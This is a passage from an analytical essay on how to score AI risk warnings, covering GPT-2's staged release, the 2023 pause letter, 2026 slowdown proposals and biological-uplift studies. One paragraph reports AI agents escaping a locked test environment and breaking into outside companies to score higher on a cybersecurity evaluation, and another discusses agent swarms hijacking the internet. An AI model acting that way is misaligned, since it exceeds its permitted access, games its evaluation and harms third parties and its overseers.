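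Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that the reviewers had called many highly uncertain risks "real", for example by treating deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The number of false alarms also depends on the unsettled cases, since counting them all as false alarms would have raised it from four to more than 30. AI warnings will probably include many unsettled cases too, so the judges should include both believers and sceptics, and report where they disagreed.

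Scorers should also publish their spreadsheet so that others can check it for errors. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) found that AI experts' predictions of when AI would arrive looked no different from those of non-experts. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that this finding came from a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed.

### A public search for failed warnings

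In late 2024, a writer sympathetic to the AI warnings asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had proved false, then published an audit of the replies. None of the replies met that standard, but several are still worth scoring on the sheet.

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, proposed rules under the EU's AI Act that put models trained with between 10^23 and 10^26 FLOP in their strictest tier. A FLOP is one basic arithmetic operation, and the total used in training is a rough measure of a model's power. The proposal described these models as potentially an existential risk if seriously misaligned, meaning that their goals differed badly from people's. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit. Critics took the threshold as a forecast that such models would be catastrophic.

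A proposed compute threshold belongs under "requested action", not under predictions. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) uses training compute as a proxy for risk, to be updated until a better measure is available, and counts about ten companies already in the top tier. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Governance Framework Figure* (2023) likewise pairs 10^26 FLOP with a tier of systems with "potential for major harm". Neither gives a probability or a date. The auditor still thought 10^23 was too low and that such proposals add to the impression of crying wolf, which is fair, because a needlessly strict rule has costs even if nobody made a false prediction.

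Another reply alleged that Stop AI once claimed that every model above 10^23 FLOP risked a sudden takeoff and extinction, and later deleted the claim. The auditor could not verify this, yet called it the most straightforward example of crying wolf. A coder should not enter the claim without its original wording. Stop AI's written proposal sets an initial limit of 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took to train, and aims to lower it to 10^12 in case algorithms improve. The lower figure is a safety margin, so a coder should not read it as a forecast that a network that small will kill anyone.

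Other people nominated Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned that AI could improve itself and overpower humanity at any point but has repeatedly refused to say when. His warnings are still unresolved, and under these rules he gets neither blame nor credit for them.

The auditor concluded that the AI safety community as a whole had not cried wolf, but added that the accusation would be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity did not appear within ten years. Most of the warnings contain no commitment this useful.

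The empty search proves little, because fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and the auditor admitted that most of the followers were on the same side of the argument. Even a motivated audience may send nothing useful. Hansen and Tickner recall that the editors of an earlier European report asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received no suitable ones, but the later search of the literature found the 88 candidates and the four genuine cases. The Twitter request also asked only for failures, so it could not have produced a hit rate.

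### What the critics' lists contain

Most of the specific entries in Jones's list of failed technology predictions have no harm to record in the "hazard" field, so they don't supply the evidence that the audit couldn't find. They include the promises about spam and Mars, Mark Zuckerberg's metaverse, and Sam Altman's more recent claim that AI will fix the climate and make everybody rich. These are reasons to distrust technology executives' promises. The list also contains undated warnings, and a coder would have to trace each one to its source before scoring it.

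Mueller's list is much better, although it is about war. A prime minister warned that the next war would wipe out European civilization. The condition, another war, was met in 1939, and the warning expired, though a lenient coder might call it partly confirmed because tens of millions of people died. The American ambassador Joseph Grew thought a war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". He gave no date, but his warning has also expired because the Soviet Union no longer exists.

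Some of the nuclear warnings could arguably count as possibly prevented. Mueller takes the peaceful outcome as a sign that people can restrain a dangerous invention once they decide to. Morgenthau's warning can't be counted this way, because he said nothing could be done.

### One invented warning, coded twice

Suppose that in January 2025 the head of a safety group tells a reporter, "By the end of the year, AI could black out a major city unless the power companies act." Over the summer, four of the country's ten power companies tighten their security. In November, hackers using AI cut the power to one suburb for an hour.

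| Field | Strict coding | Loose coding |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | AI causes a blackout across a whole major city | AI helps cause a blackout anywhere in a major city's area |
| Probability | Blank | Blank |
| Deadline | December 31, 2025 | Around the end of 2025 |
| Condition | Held, since most companies did nothing | Held, since most companies did nothing |
| Requested action | Better security at power companies | Better security at power companies |
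| State | Expired | Fulfilled |

A third coder might just as honestly call the warning partly confirmed because of the suburb, and a fourth might call it possibly prevented because of the four companies.

In the two-type model, if the listener starts at 50 percent trust and reads "could" as a bold claim, with the earlier rates of 80 and 10 percent, the strict coding lowers her trust to 18 percent and the loose coding raises it to 89 percent. If she reads "could" as a more cautious claim, with rates of 20 and 2 percent, her trust becomes 45 percent under the strict coding and 91 percent under the loose coding. Her reading of "could" therefore makes a large difference only if the warning is coded as having failed.

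## GPT-2's delayed release and the 2023 pause letter: were they testable warnings?

OpenAI's delay of GPT-2 and the 2023 pause letter were both precautionary, and a precautionary call commits its source to much less than a forecast does. We need to establish how much each source committed to before scoring either episode. Both are easy examples for anyone who accuses AI's warners of crying wolf, because OpenAI released the whole model nine months later with no visible disaster, and AI companies ignored the letter and no civilizational catastrophe followed.

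### The probability behind a precaution

If a company is acting sensibly, withholding a product shows only that it thinks the probability of harm exceeds the cost-loss ratio. Suppose a delay costs $2 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million. The ratio is 2 percent, so an outsider can conclude only that the company's estimate is above 2 percent, whether it is 3 percent or 90 percent.

Later the company releases the product and nothing bad happens. A listener who compares a real risk of 2 percent with no risk gets a likelihood ratio of 0.98, and her trust falls from 50 percent to 49.5. If the delay had cost $50 million, withholding would have implied a probability of harm above 50 percent, and the same outcome would have cut her trust to 33 percent. A harmless release is therefore much stronger evidence about a source's judgment when the precaution was expensive than when it was cheap.

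A $2 million delay that would remove only a quarter of the danger implies a probability above 8 percent, because a less effective measure is worth taking only if the harm is more likely. This inference also requires that whoever decides on the delay bears its cost. A company that gains free publicity by holding a product back may lose no money overall, in which case its restraint isn't evidence of danger. The charge that such warnings are marketing matters here for that reason.

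People who take precautions usually explain what the system can do, how it would lead to harm, how soon, and why the measure would help. Others can check these claims. Experiments can settle the ones about capability and mechanism within months. A claim about timing needs a date to be testable. To judge whether the measure was useful, a scorer has to work out what would have happened without it, which is usually the hardest part.

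### What OpenAI claimed about GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing the full GPT-2 model, citing concern that people would use large language models to generate "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". It listed misuses it could imagine, but gave no probability or date for any of them. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. The only deadline it set was for itself, to discuss the strategy again in six months.

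The press coverage was much less tentative. The Gradient's *OpenAI*, an essay urging the company to publish the model, describes a flurry of stories about AI research becoming "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in OpenAI's announcement. A listener who remembers the headline will count it as a bold warning that failed. Using the earlier rates for bold warnings, 80 and 10 percent, her trust falls from 50 to 18 percent. If she had instead read the announcement and thought the delay implied a risk of about 2 percent, her trust would fall only to 49.5 percent. OpenAI is still partly responsible for the alarm, since it announced that it was withholding the model in the same post as its most impressive samples of machine-written text.

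Researchers disagreed about the decision at the time. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that GPT-2 was not comparable to Photoshop, which had also made fakery easier, because fake media had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) presented the case for release, which its author thought had received too little careful attention. The author was not ready to say whether OpenAI should have released the model.

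### The staged release

OpenAI decided to release GPT-2 in stages only in May, MIT Technology Review reported. It then published steadily larger versions, with size measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from three of the versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
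|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score published |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The evidence supported the claim about capability. In an earlier Cornell test that OpenAI described in August, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist presumably would.

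There was also evidence for the claim about mechanism. OpenAI reported in November that a center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist material, producing models that could write propaganda for each ideology. This showed that misuse was possible, but not that anyone outside a research project had tried it.

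Detection turned out to be hard. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to rely on alone. If one post in a hundred were machine-written and the detector were right 95 percent of the time about both kinds, only 16 percent of the posts it flagged would be machine-written, because it would wrongly flag more human posts than it caught machine-written ones. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the bottom of the range that OpenAI thought a working system would need, the figure would be 91 percent.

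OpenAI released the full model in November partly because readers found its text only slightly more credible than that of the version already public. It also reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Under the cost-loss rule, the release implied that OpenAI now put the remaining danger below the cost-loss ratio. OpenAI ended the precaution properly, by collecting evidence before changing its policy.

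The finding about misuse is weaker than it sounds, because the public had only the smaller versions for those nine months and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. The period since November 2019, when the full model became available for anyone to download, is a better test. No major abuse of GPT-2 itself seems to have come to light since then, but bigger models soon overtook it, so spammers had little reason to use it.

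The delay's usefulness is much more doubtful. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. By November other organizations had released models larger than the one OpenAI was still holding back. In the delay's favor, OpenAI knew of no public model of GPT-2's full size in August, six months after the announcement, and two other groups of developers had adopted staged releases. The delay seems to have gained several months, and could not have gained much more. In that time researchers learned how convincing GPT-2's text was and how hard it was to detect.

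*GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes at length from an essay by Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2019 announcement, looking back on it. By then, a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train. Clark thought that forecasts based on a good understanding of the technology do eventually come true, but that people like him had a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely. He called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now, and he warned that governments rarely give back powers. He still supported the announcement's recommendation that governments monitor AI's effects more systematically.

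### Machine-written spam and propaganda since 2019

OpenAI's stated fear concerned "large language models", not only GPT-2, so evidence from the use of later models is also relevant. In 2024 Josh Goldstein and colleagues published a propaganda experiment with more than 8,000 Americans, using GPT-3, a successor more than a hundred times as large as GPT-2. Among people who had read nothing, 24 percent agreed with the propagandists' claims, compared with 47 percent of those who read real covert propaganda and 44 percent of those who read GPT-3's imitations.

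Actual propagandists had less success. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had shut down five covert influence campaigns, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel, that had used its models to write posts and comments. It found no sign that the models had meaningfully increased the campaigns' audiences. Spam is the clearer case. In 2025 the email security company Barracuda, working with university researchers, estimated that about half of all spam was machine-written. The estimate depends on a detector, so it has some of the weaknesses that OpenAI found in its own detector.

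Whether the GPT-2 warning came true depends on how a coder defines the hazard. Widespread abuse of GPT-2 itself did not happen within any reasonable deadline. People did eventually use language models to mass-produce spam and propaganda, but several years later than someone who read the 2019 headlines as a warning of imminent danger would have expected. This closely fits Clark's verdict. A fair score gives OpenAI credit for the mechanism but none for timing, because it never named a date.

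### The pause letter, claim by claim

The Future of Life Institute collected 31,810 signatures for its March 2023 letter, which mixes questions, factual claims and demands.

The pause letter's questions are its most quotable and least testable part. The signers asked whether "we" should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace us, and risk losing control of civilization. These questions plainly imply that the harms are possible, but a question is neither true nor false. A coder who turns "Should we automate away all the jobs?" into "AI will automate away all the jobs" attributes to the signers a warning they didn't give.

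The signers mainly wanted a six-month pause that was public and verifiable and included all the key companies. If the companies did not agree quickly, governments should impose it. Developers would use the time to write shared safety rules, audited by outside experts, to ensure that systems following them were safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The signers also wanted new regulators, a way to mark machine-made content, and legal liability for harm caused by AI.

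The six months in the 2023 letter was the length of the proposed pause. The signers gave no date for any harm, so they did not predict a disaster by September 2023. The companies did not pause, so no outcome can show whether a pause would have helped. This includes the AI incidents of 2026, which supporters might cite as preventable, and the quiet months of 2023, which critics might cite as evidence that no pause was needed.

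The signers' factual claims were that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, that laboratories were in an "out-of-control race", and that nobody could "understand, predict, or reliably control" the systems the laboratories were building.

If companies were locked in a race, they should have kept training stronger models even when their own leaders wanted to slow down. They did keep training them, but in 2023 that was poor evidence of a race, because companies that thought the pause pointless would have done the same. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down "made little sense back then". The evidence from 2026 is better, because by then many people inside the companies wanted the option of slowing down and told the US government that competition was stopping any one company from doing so alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum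 grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by carrying on whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everybody stopped.

"Out-of-control" was still too strong. The same Axios article reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said a security breach had forced the company to pause its training. A company that can pause on its own has some control over its speed, even though it is under pressure.

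That breach also bears on the claim about control. If nobody can reliably control these systems, developers should sometimes fail to contain them. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. People who thought in 2023 that language models were only elaborate autocomplete would have given this a very low probability, so it should count in the signers' favor. It only partly confirms their warning, because the agents did not take control of anything close to a civilization.

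The pause letter comes closest to a claim about timing where its signers reply to OpenAI. The company had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast companies increased the computing power they used. The signers quoted this and answered, "We agree. That point is now." In July 2026 OpenAI still said that the world would need to slow AI's advance "at some point in the future", in a statement that thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Neither side has said what observation would show that the point had arrived.

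Amodei argues that the signers called for a pause too early for it to be useful. He says the models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so doing safety research on them would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

Under the cost-loss rule, whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how much of the danger it would remove. In an invented example, a pause costs $100 billion in delayed benefits and the harm would cost $10 trillion. If the pause removed the whole danger, it would be worthwhile at any probability of harm above 1 percent. If it removed a twentieth of the danger, the probability would have to be above 20 percent. If Amodei is right that companies could have done almost nothing with the time, no probability would have justified the pause.

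His argument is a good reason to doubt that researchers would have made today's models safe by studying GPT-4. It is a much weaker objection to the rest of the letter, because regulators and auditors take years to set up and can start work before a dangerous model exists.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

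There is almost nothing here to score, because the signers gave no probability, date, mechanism or recommended action. Governments give pandemics and nuclear war priority because they could kill millions of people, whether or not they could kill everyone, so the comparison with those dangers doesn't provide even a rough estimate. The cost-loss rule doesn't help either, because a source that asks for no particular action has named no cost. Its request implies only that the probability is not negligible.

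The statement does show that the heads of the leading companies were willing to publicly acknowledge that extinction was possible. That makes it easier to check any later reassurance they give against what they signed.

### Calls to slow down in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by employees of the leading AI companies, published in late July. It had 1,324 signatures by August 2 (Willison, 2026). The signers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the companies believed they "could be close" to automating AI research. They saw a real risk that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results.

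The AI workers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI down. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the tools would be used if it ever becomes necessary. Unlike the people who signed the 2023 letter, the workers did not ask anybody to stop. Preparing this option requires little now, so the request implies only a low probability of harm, and a few uneventful years would hardly count against the people who made it.

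Some signers hold views that go far beyond the joint statement. In a personal comment beside it, Leo Gao of OpenAI describes a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. A coder should record that view under Gao's name only.

Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026 contains a rarer kind of warning, one with a date. After the July breach, he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and of doing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He assumed the agents would behave about as badly as those in July but be more capable. The 12-month limit runs out in September 2027.

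Amodei's claim about a swarm is much easier to score than anything in the pause letter, though it needs careful coding. He wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, which is a claim about ability. Tests on simulated networks could support it even if no swarm ever attacks the real internet, and a year without an attack would not refute it. The coder should therefore make separate entries for the ability and the attack, with a low probability for the attack because Amodei never said it would happen. She should also define now what would count as prevention, so that the definition can't be chosen later to excuse a failed warning.

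In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) moves from warning about AI to proposing legislation. He again rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and proposes five elements for a law on the most advanced AI: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the speed limit would require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next.

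Anthropic also took steps of its own, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists:

- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable.
- It has put off the main stage of training its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more.
- It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.
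- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security, on top of dozens who have already moved.

Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments, though he has said the 14 days could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argued that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that a large company can absorb, and that they would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses use. Karpf (2026), who is much friendlier to regulation, had already pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

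Sacks is right that the burden of a precaution varies by company, and these rules would be hard on a new company trying to catch up with the leaders. The point about small models is weaker, because Parekh describes the rules as applying only to companies at or near the frontier. A proposal can also benefit the person who makes it and still address a real danger. Regulatory capture would be a reason to redesign the law and to give less weight to Amodei's support for it as evidence of danger, but we can't use it to judge how likely the harm is.

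Sacks had made a different objection in September, that AI companies don't need Washington's permission to slow down. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, took this point as exposing the companies. On this view, they would stop if they thought the danger was real.

But slowing down alone may not be worthwhile even for a company that believes in the danger. Suppose, with invented figures, that four companies would each lose $1 billion by slowing down, and that together they would eliminate the danger of a $400 billion loss. A joint slowdown is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 1 percent. One company acting alone might remove only a hundredth of the danger, because its rivals would soon build the same thing, so slowing down would be worthwhile only if the probability were above 25 percent. A company that keeps going may therefore still believe the probability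 is as high as 25 percent. Any company could use this reasoning as an excuse, so it matters whether one ever accepts a real loss by itself.

Anthropic's delays are a start. Amodei argues that six weeks is a lot when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors did not seem to see the delays as much of a sacrifice. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the news. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the 14-day wait is hopelessly small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a dangerous level once it is improving itself. Six 14-day waits would then add 12 weeks.

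Amodei's actions put rough limits on what he believes. He is slowing down, which implies that he thinks the danger is large enough to justify a delay of weeks, but since he continues to build, he seems to think either that it is too small to justify stopping or that stopping alone would achieve too little. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

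The 2026 calls are in some respects easier to test than the 2023 ones. Outsiders with enough access could check whether Anthropic waits the 14 days and whether its next training run begins in January or later. The period covered by Amodei's botnet warning will have ended by September 2027. But nobody can yet test the legislation because, like the 2023 pause, it has not been put into effect. Eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the companies had signed at the White House.

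### Untestable alarm or reasonable insurance

A critic can treat all these episodes as alarms, while a defender can treat them as insurance. If they are alarms, we can ask what the source predicted and whether any outcome could have proved it wrong. If they are insurance, the absence of a disaster doesn't make them foolish, just as a homeowner isn't foolish to insure a house that never burns down. But insurance can still be too expensive or fail to cover the loss.

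| Case | As an alarm | As insurance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's delayed release | Right about capability and mechanism; no known major harm from GPT-2 itself; spam from later models came true, with no date to judge it by | Cheap, with little cover because others could copy the model; defensible for a few months |
| Pause letter | Racing largely borne out; lack of control partly confirmed; the feared harms still open, with no deadline | Expensive, and never bought; its value depends on how much anyone could have done with six months in 2023 |
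| Extinction statement | Open, with no deadline and no way to collect if it comes true | No policy on offer, so no price to judge |
| *Pacing the Frontier* | Automated AI research "could be close": open, with no date | Very cheap, but worthless unless governments build the tools and use them |
| Amodei's 2026 essays | Botnet warning open until September 2027 | The company's own delays are cheap and small; the proposed law would cost more and cover more, but has not passed |

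GPT-2's delayed release is more fairly read as insurance than as a forecast, because OpenAI said openly that it was unsure and lifted the restriction when the evidence came in. The extinction statement does badly on either reading. The pause letter is harder to classify because its signers combined factual claims, which have held up fairly well, with a demand whose value nobody can now measure.

Defenders who choose the insurance reading can say that OpenAI implied only a small risk and so deserves almost no blame for the quiet that followed GPT-2, but they can't also credit it with boldly predicting the spam of 2025.

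The insurance reading also becomes testable if a source warns of small risks often enough, as with the friend who warned about every dose of the drug. If a company withheld 50 models, each time implying a separate 2 percent risk, and later released them all without harm, a listener's trust should fall from 50 to 27 percent. AI companies have withheld far fewer than 50 models. Anthropic added one in 2026 when, Scientific American reports, it declined to release its Mythos model publicly because it considered the model too good at finding software vulnerabilities.

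## Scoring the warnings about AI and biological weapons

The biological warning in Amodei's 2023 Senate testimony is easier to score than the pause letter because he gave a time frame, which ended in July 2026. No biological attack carried out with AI's help has come to light. But Amodei warned about what AI would be able to do, and much has to happen between an AI gaining an ability and someone using it to kill people, so the lack of a known attack doesn't by itself make the warning a false alarm. Researchers have measured some of the steps in between, so we can score part of the warning without waiting for an attack.

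### Splitting a warning into links

The route from a chatbot to an epidemic has at least five links:

1. AI models know the relevant biology.
2. They help untrained people solve biology problems on paper.
3. They help untrained people do the work in a laboratory.
4. Somebody uses them to attempt an attack.
5. The attack causes mass harm.

The second and third links concern biological uplift, the extra ability an AI system gives a person at biology tasks compared with someone who has only the internet.

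Suppose a warner assigns the five links probabilities of 90, 80, 50, 10 and 20 percent, each assuming that the earlier links hold. These figures are invented. Multiplying them gives a 0.7 percent chance of mass harm. A sceptic who agrees about the last two links but assigns 50, 30 and 10 percent to the first three puts the chance at 0.03 percent. If no mass harm occurs, a listener who began with 50 percent trust in the warner should lower it only to 49.8 percent.

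The earlier links distinguish between the two people much better. If the first two hold and the third fails, the odds in the warner's favor change by a factor of 0.9/0.5 × 0.8/0.3 × 0.5/0.9, or about 2.7. The listener's trust rises to 73 percent even though the warner was wrong about the laboratory.

The comparison with the sceptic prevents a warner from rigging the score by adding links that everybody expected to hold. A link doesn't change trust in the warner if both of them gave it the same probability. If the sceptic had also given the first two links 90 and 80 percent, only the laboratory failure would count, and trust in the warner would fall to 36 percent.

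The links also have to be necessary. The third link, in which AI teaches laboratory skills to a beginner, isn't necessary if the attacker is a trained biologist, so its failure rules out only one route to the harm.

### What the warners committed themselves to

Amodei told the senators that some steps in making a biological weapon require expertise that can't be found on Google or in a textbook. Anthropic had found that the AI of 2023 could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". He warned of a "substantial risk" that AI would "fill in all the missing pieces" within two to three years, and worried that this could greatly widen the range of people technically able to carry out a large attack. He gave no probability for that risk and no date for an attack.

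His spoken sentence in Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* includes the phrase "enabling many more actors to carry out large-scale biological attacks" but leaves out his condition that nobody put proper guardrails in place. Anyone who heard only that sentence would hold him to a stronger claim than the one he submitted in writing. A coder should enter the written version, with July 2026 as the deadline, and note the spoken version beside it.

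The central warnings in two academic papers from 2023 have no deadlines or probabilities. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, described an hour-long class exercise at MIT in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemics. They concluded that AI would make viruses capable of causing a pandemic "widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified", though they wrote that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a beginner through the process. The exercise had no comparison group using only the internet, so it could not measure how much the chatbots added. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished two dangers. Language models might make misuse easier for people without expertise, while specialized biological design tools, combined with language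 models, might increase the maximum harm anyone could do.

In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons of mass destruction. The company said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them, and that it might remove them if it found the model did not. This was a precaution, and like GPT-2's delayed release, it implies only that the company thought the risk justified the safeguards.

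A month later OpenAI made an actual forecast. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), the company said it expected upcoming models to reach "High" capability, meaning they could meaningfully help beginners with basic training create biological or chemical threats. It gave no date. The company's head of safety systems said that some successors of its o3 model would probably reach that level, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). OpenAI soon put its ChatGPT Agent in that category, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. Read literally, the forecast came true within weeks, but OpenAI both made the forecast and judged the result. The label meant that the company saw a risk that the model could meaningfully help beginners, which is weaker than having shown that it could.

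So among these warnings only Amodei's had a deadline that has passed.

### Evidence on paper

The early studies found that language models gave attackers very little help. In early 2024, researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, had 36 people draw up plans for biological attacks, some with language models and some with only the internet. Experts who scored the plans found no significant difference. Scores were slightly higher with one model and slightly lower with the other. The participants used public versions of the models, which often refused to answer.

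OpenAI's study from the same period included 50 people with biology doctorates and 50 students. The experts who had AI used a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. Access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of answers by 0.88 points on a 10-point scale for the experts and by 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant. The results of both studies roughly matched Amodei's 2023 description of a model that could help with some things, but unreliably.

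By early 2025 the models' answers showed far more knowledge. According to a post from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 percent of the expert virologists tested on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. That is strong evidence for the first link.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested the second. They gave beginners eight sets of difficult biology problems to solve at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI, while 47 people with technical backgrounds typically did one task each, under one condition. Beginners were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (plausible range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also taken four of the tests without AI, and the beginners with AI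 did better than them on three.

The samples were small and some participants already had experience writing prompts, but these limitations probably don't explain such a large effect. The AI models working alone often beat the beginners who were using them, so the beginners weren't getting as much help from the models as they could have. However, the tasks were mostly exam questions and computer exercises, which are very different from doing laboratory work.

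### Evidence in the laboratory

In a 2025 pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, ten beginners tried to get bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a standard exercise. Those with AI did somewhat better, but with only ten people the difference could easily have been due to chance.

The main evidence comes from a much larger experiment by Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to use the internet either alone or with the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks resembling the stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence,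 using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques, and the scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, so the trial provided no sign that AI improved completion. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

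The AI group appeared to do better on smaller measures. In that group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect. The AI group was also ahead on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

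The trial is good evidence against a dramatic effect in mid-2025 but only weak evidence against a moderate one, so how much it should lower a listener's confidence in the third link depends on the size of the effect she expected. The trial was big enough to detect the rise its designers expected, from 18.8 to 40.4 percent, but so few people finished that it could easily have missed a smaller one. Hong and colleagues calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting it. A null result would then turn up 64 percent of the time, compared with about 95 percent if AI made no difference. A listener who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower her confidence in the doubling from 50 to 40 percent. If she had thought a tripling of the odds as likely as no effect, her confidence in the tripling should fall from 50 to 22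 percent, because the trial had a 73 percent chance of detecting it.

The trial also left out some of the hardest parts, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, which an attacker would have to find. But the companies' safety filters were switched off, so the result shows roughly what the models could do without them. This makes the trial unusually useful for scoring Amodei's warning, which was about AI without guardrails. It took place almost exactly two years after his testimony, at the early end of the range he gave.

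### What forecasters had expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people before the wet lab study's results were known: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). They asked what share of each group in the study would complete the three core tasks.

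| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Nearly all the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. This counts against the warnings at the third link, even though the forecasters never called their estimates warnings. The virologists were furthest off, but mainly because they overestimated beginners in general. Judging by the ratio of median estimates with and without AI, the virologists expected AI to make success 1.3 times as likely, while the superforecasters expected it to make success twice as likely. The virologists seem to have forgotten how hard laboratory work is for beginners because they know it so well themselves.

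Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3 percent before the forecasters saw the trial's results and 0.2 percent afterwards. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. They treated success in the laboratory as relevant to the risk but far from decisive. When asked to imagine a later trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5 to 25 percent, they put the risk at 0.7 percent.

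These forecasts are much better than most in this field because they include a probability, a deadline and a defined harm. But if the harm does not occur in 2028, that result will hardly distinguish a person who said 0.3 percent from one who said zero.

### Why the 2025 trial does not settle 2026

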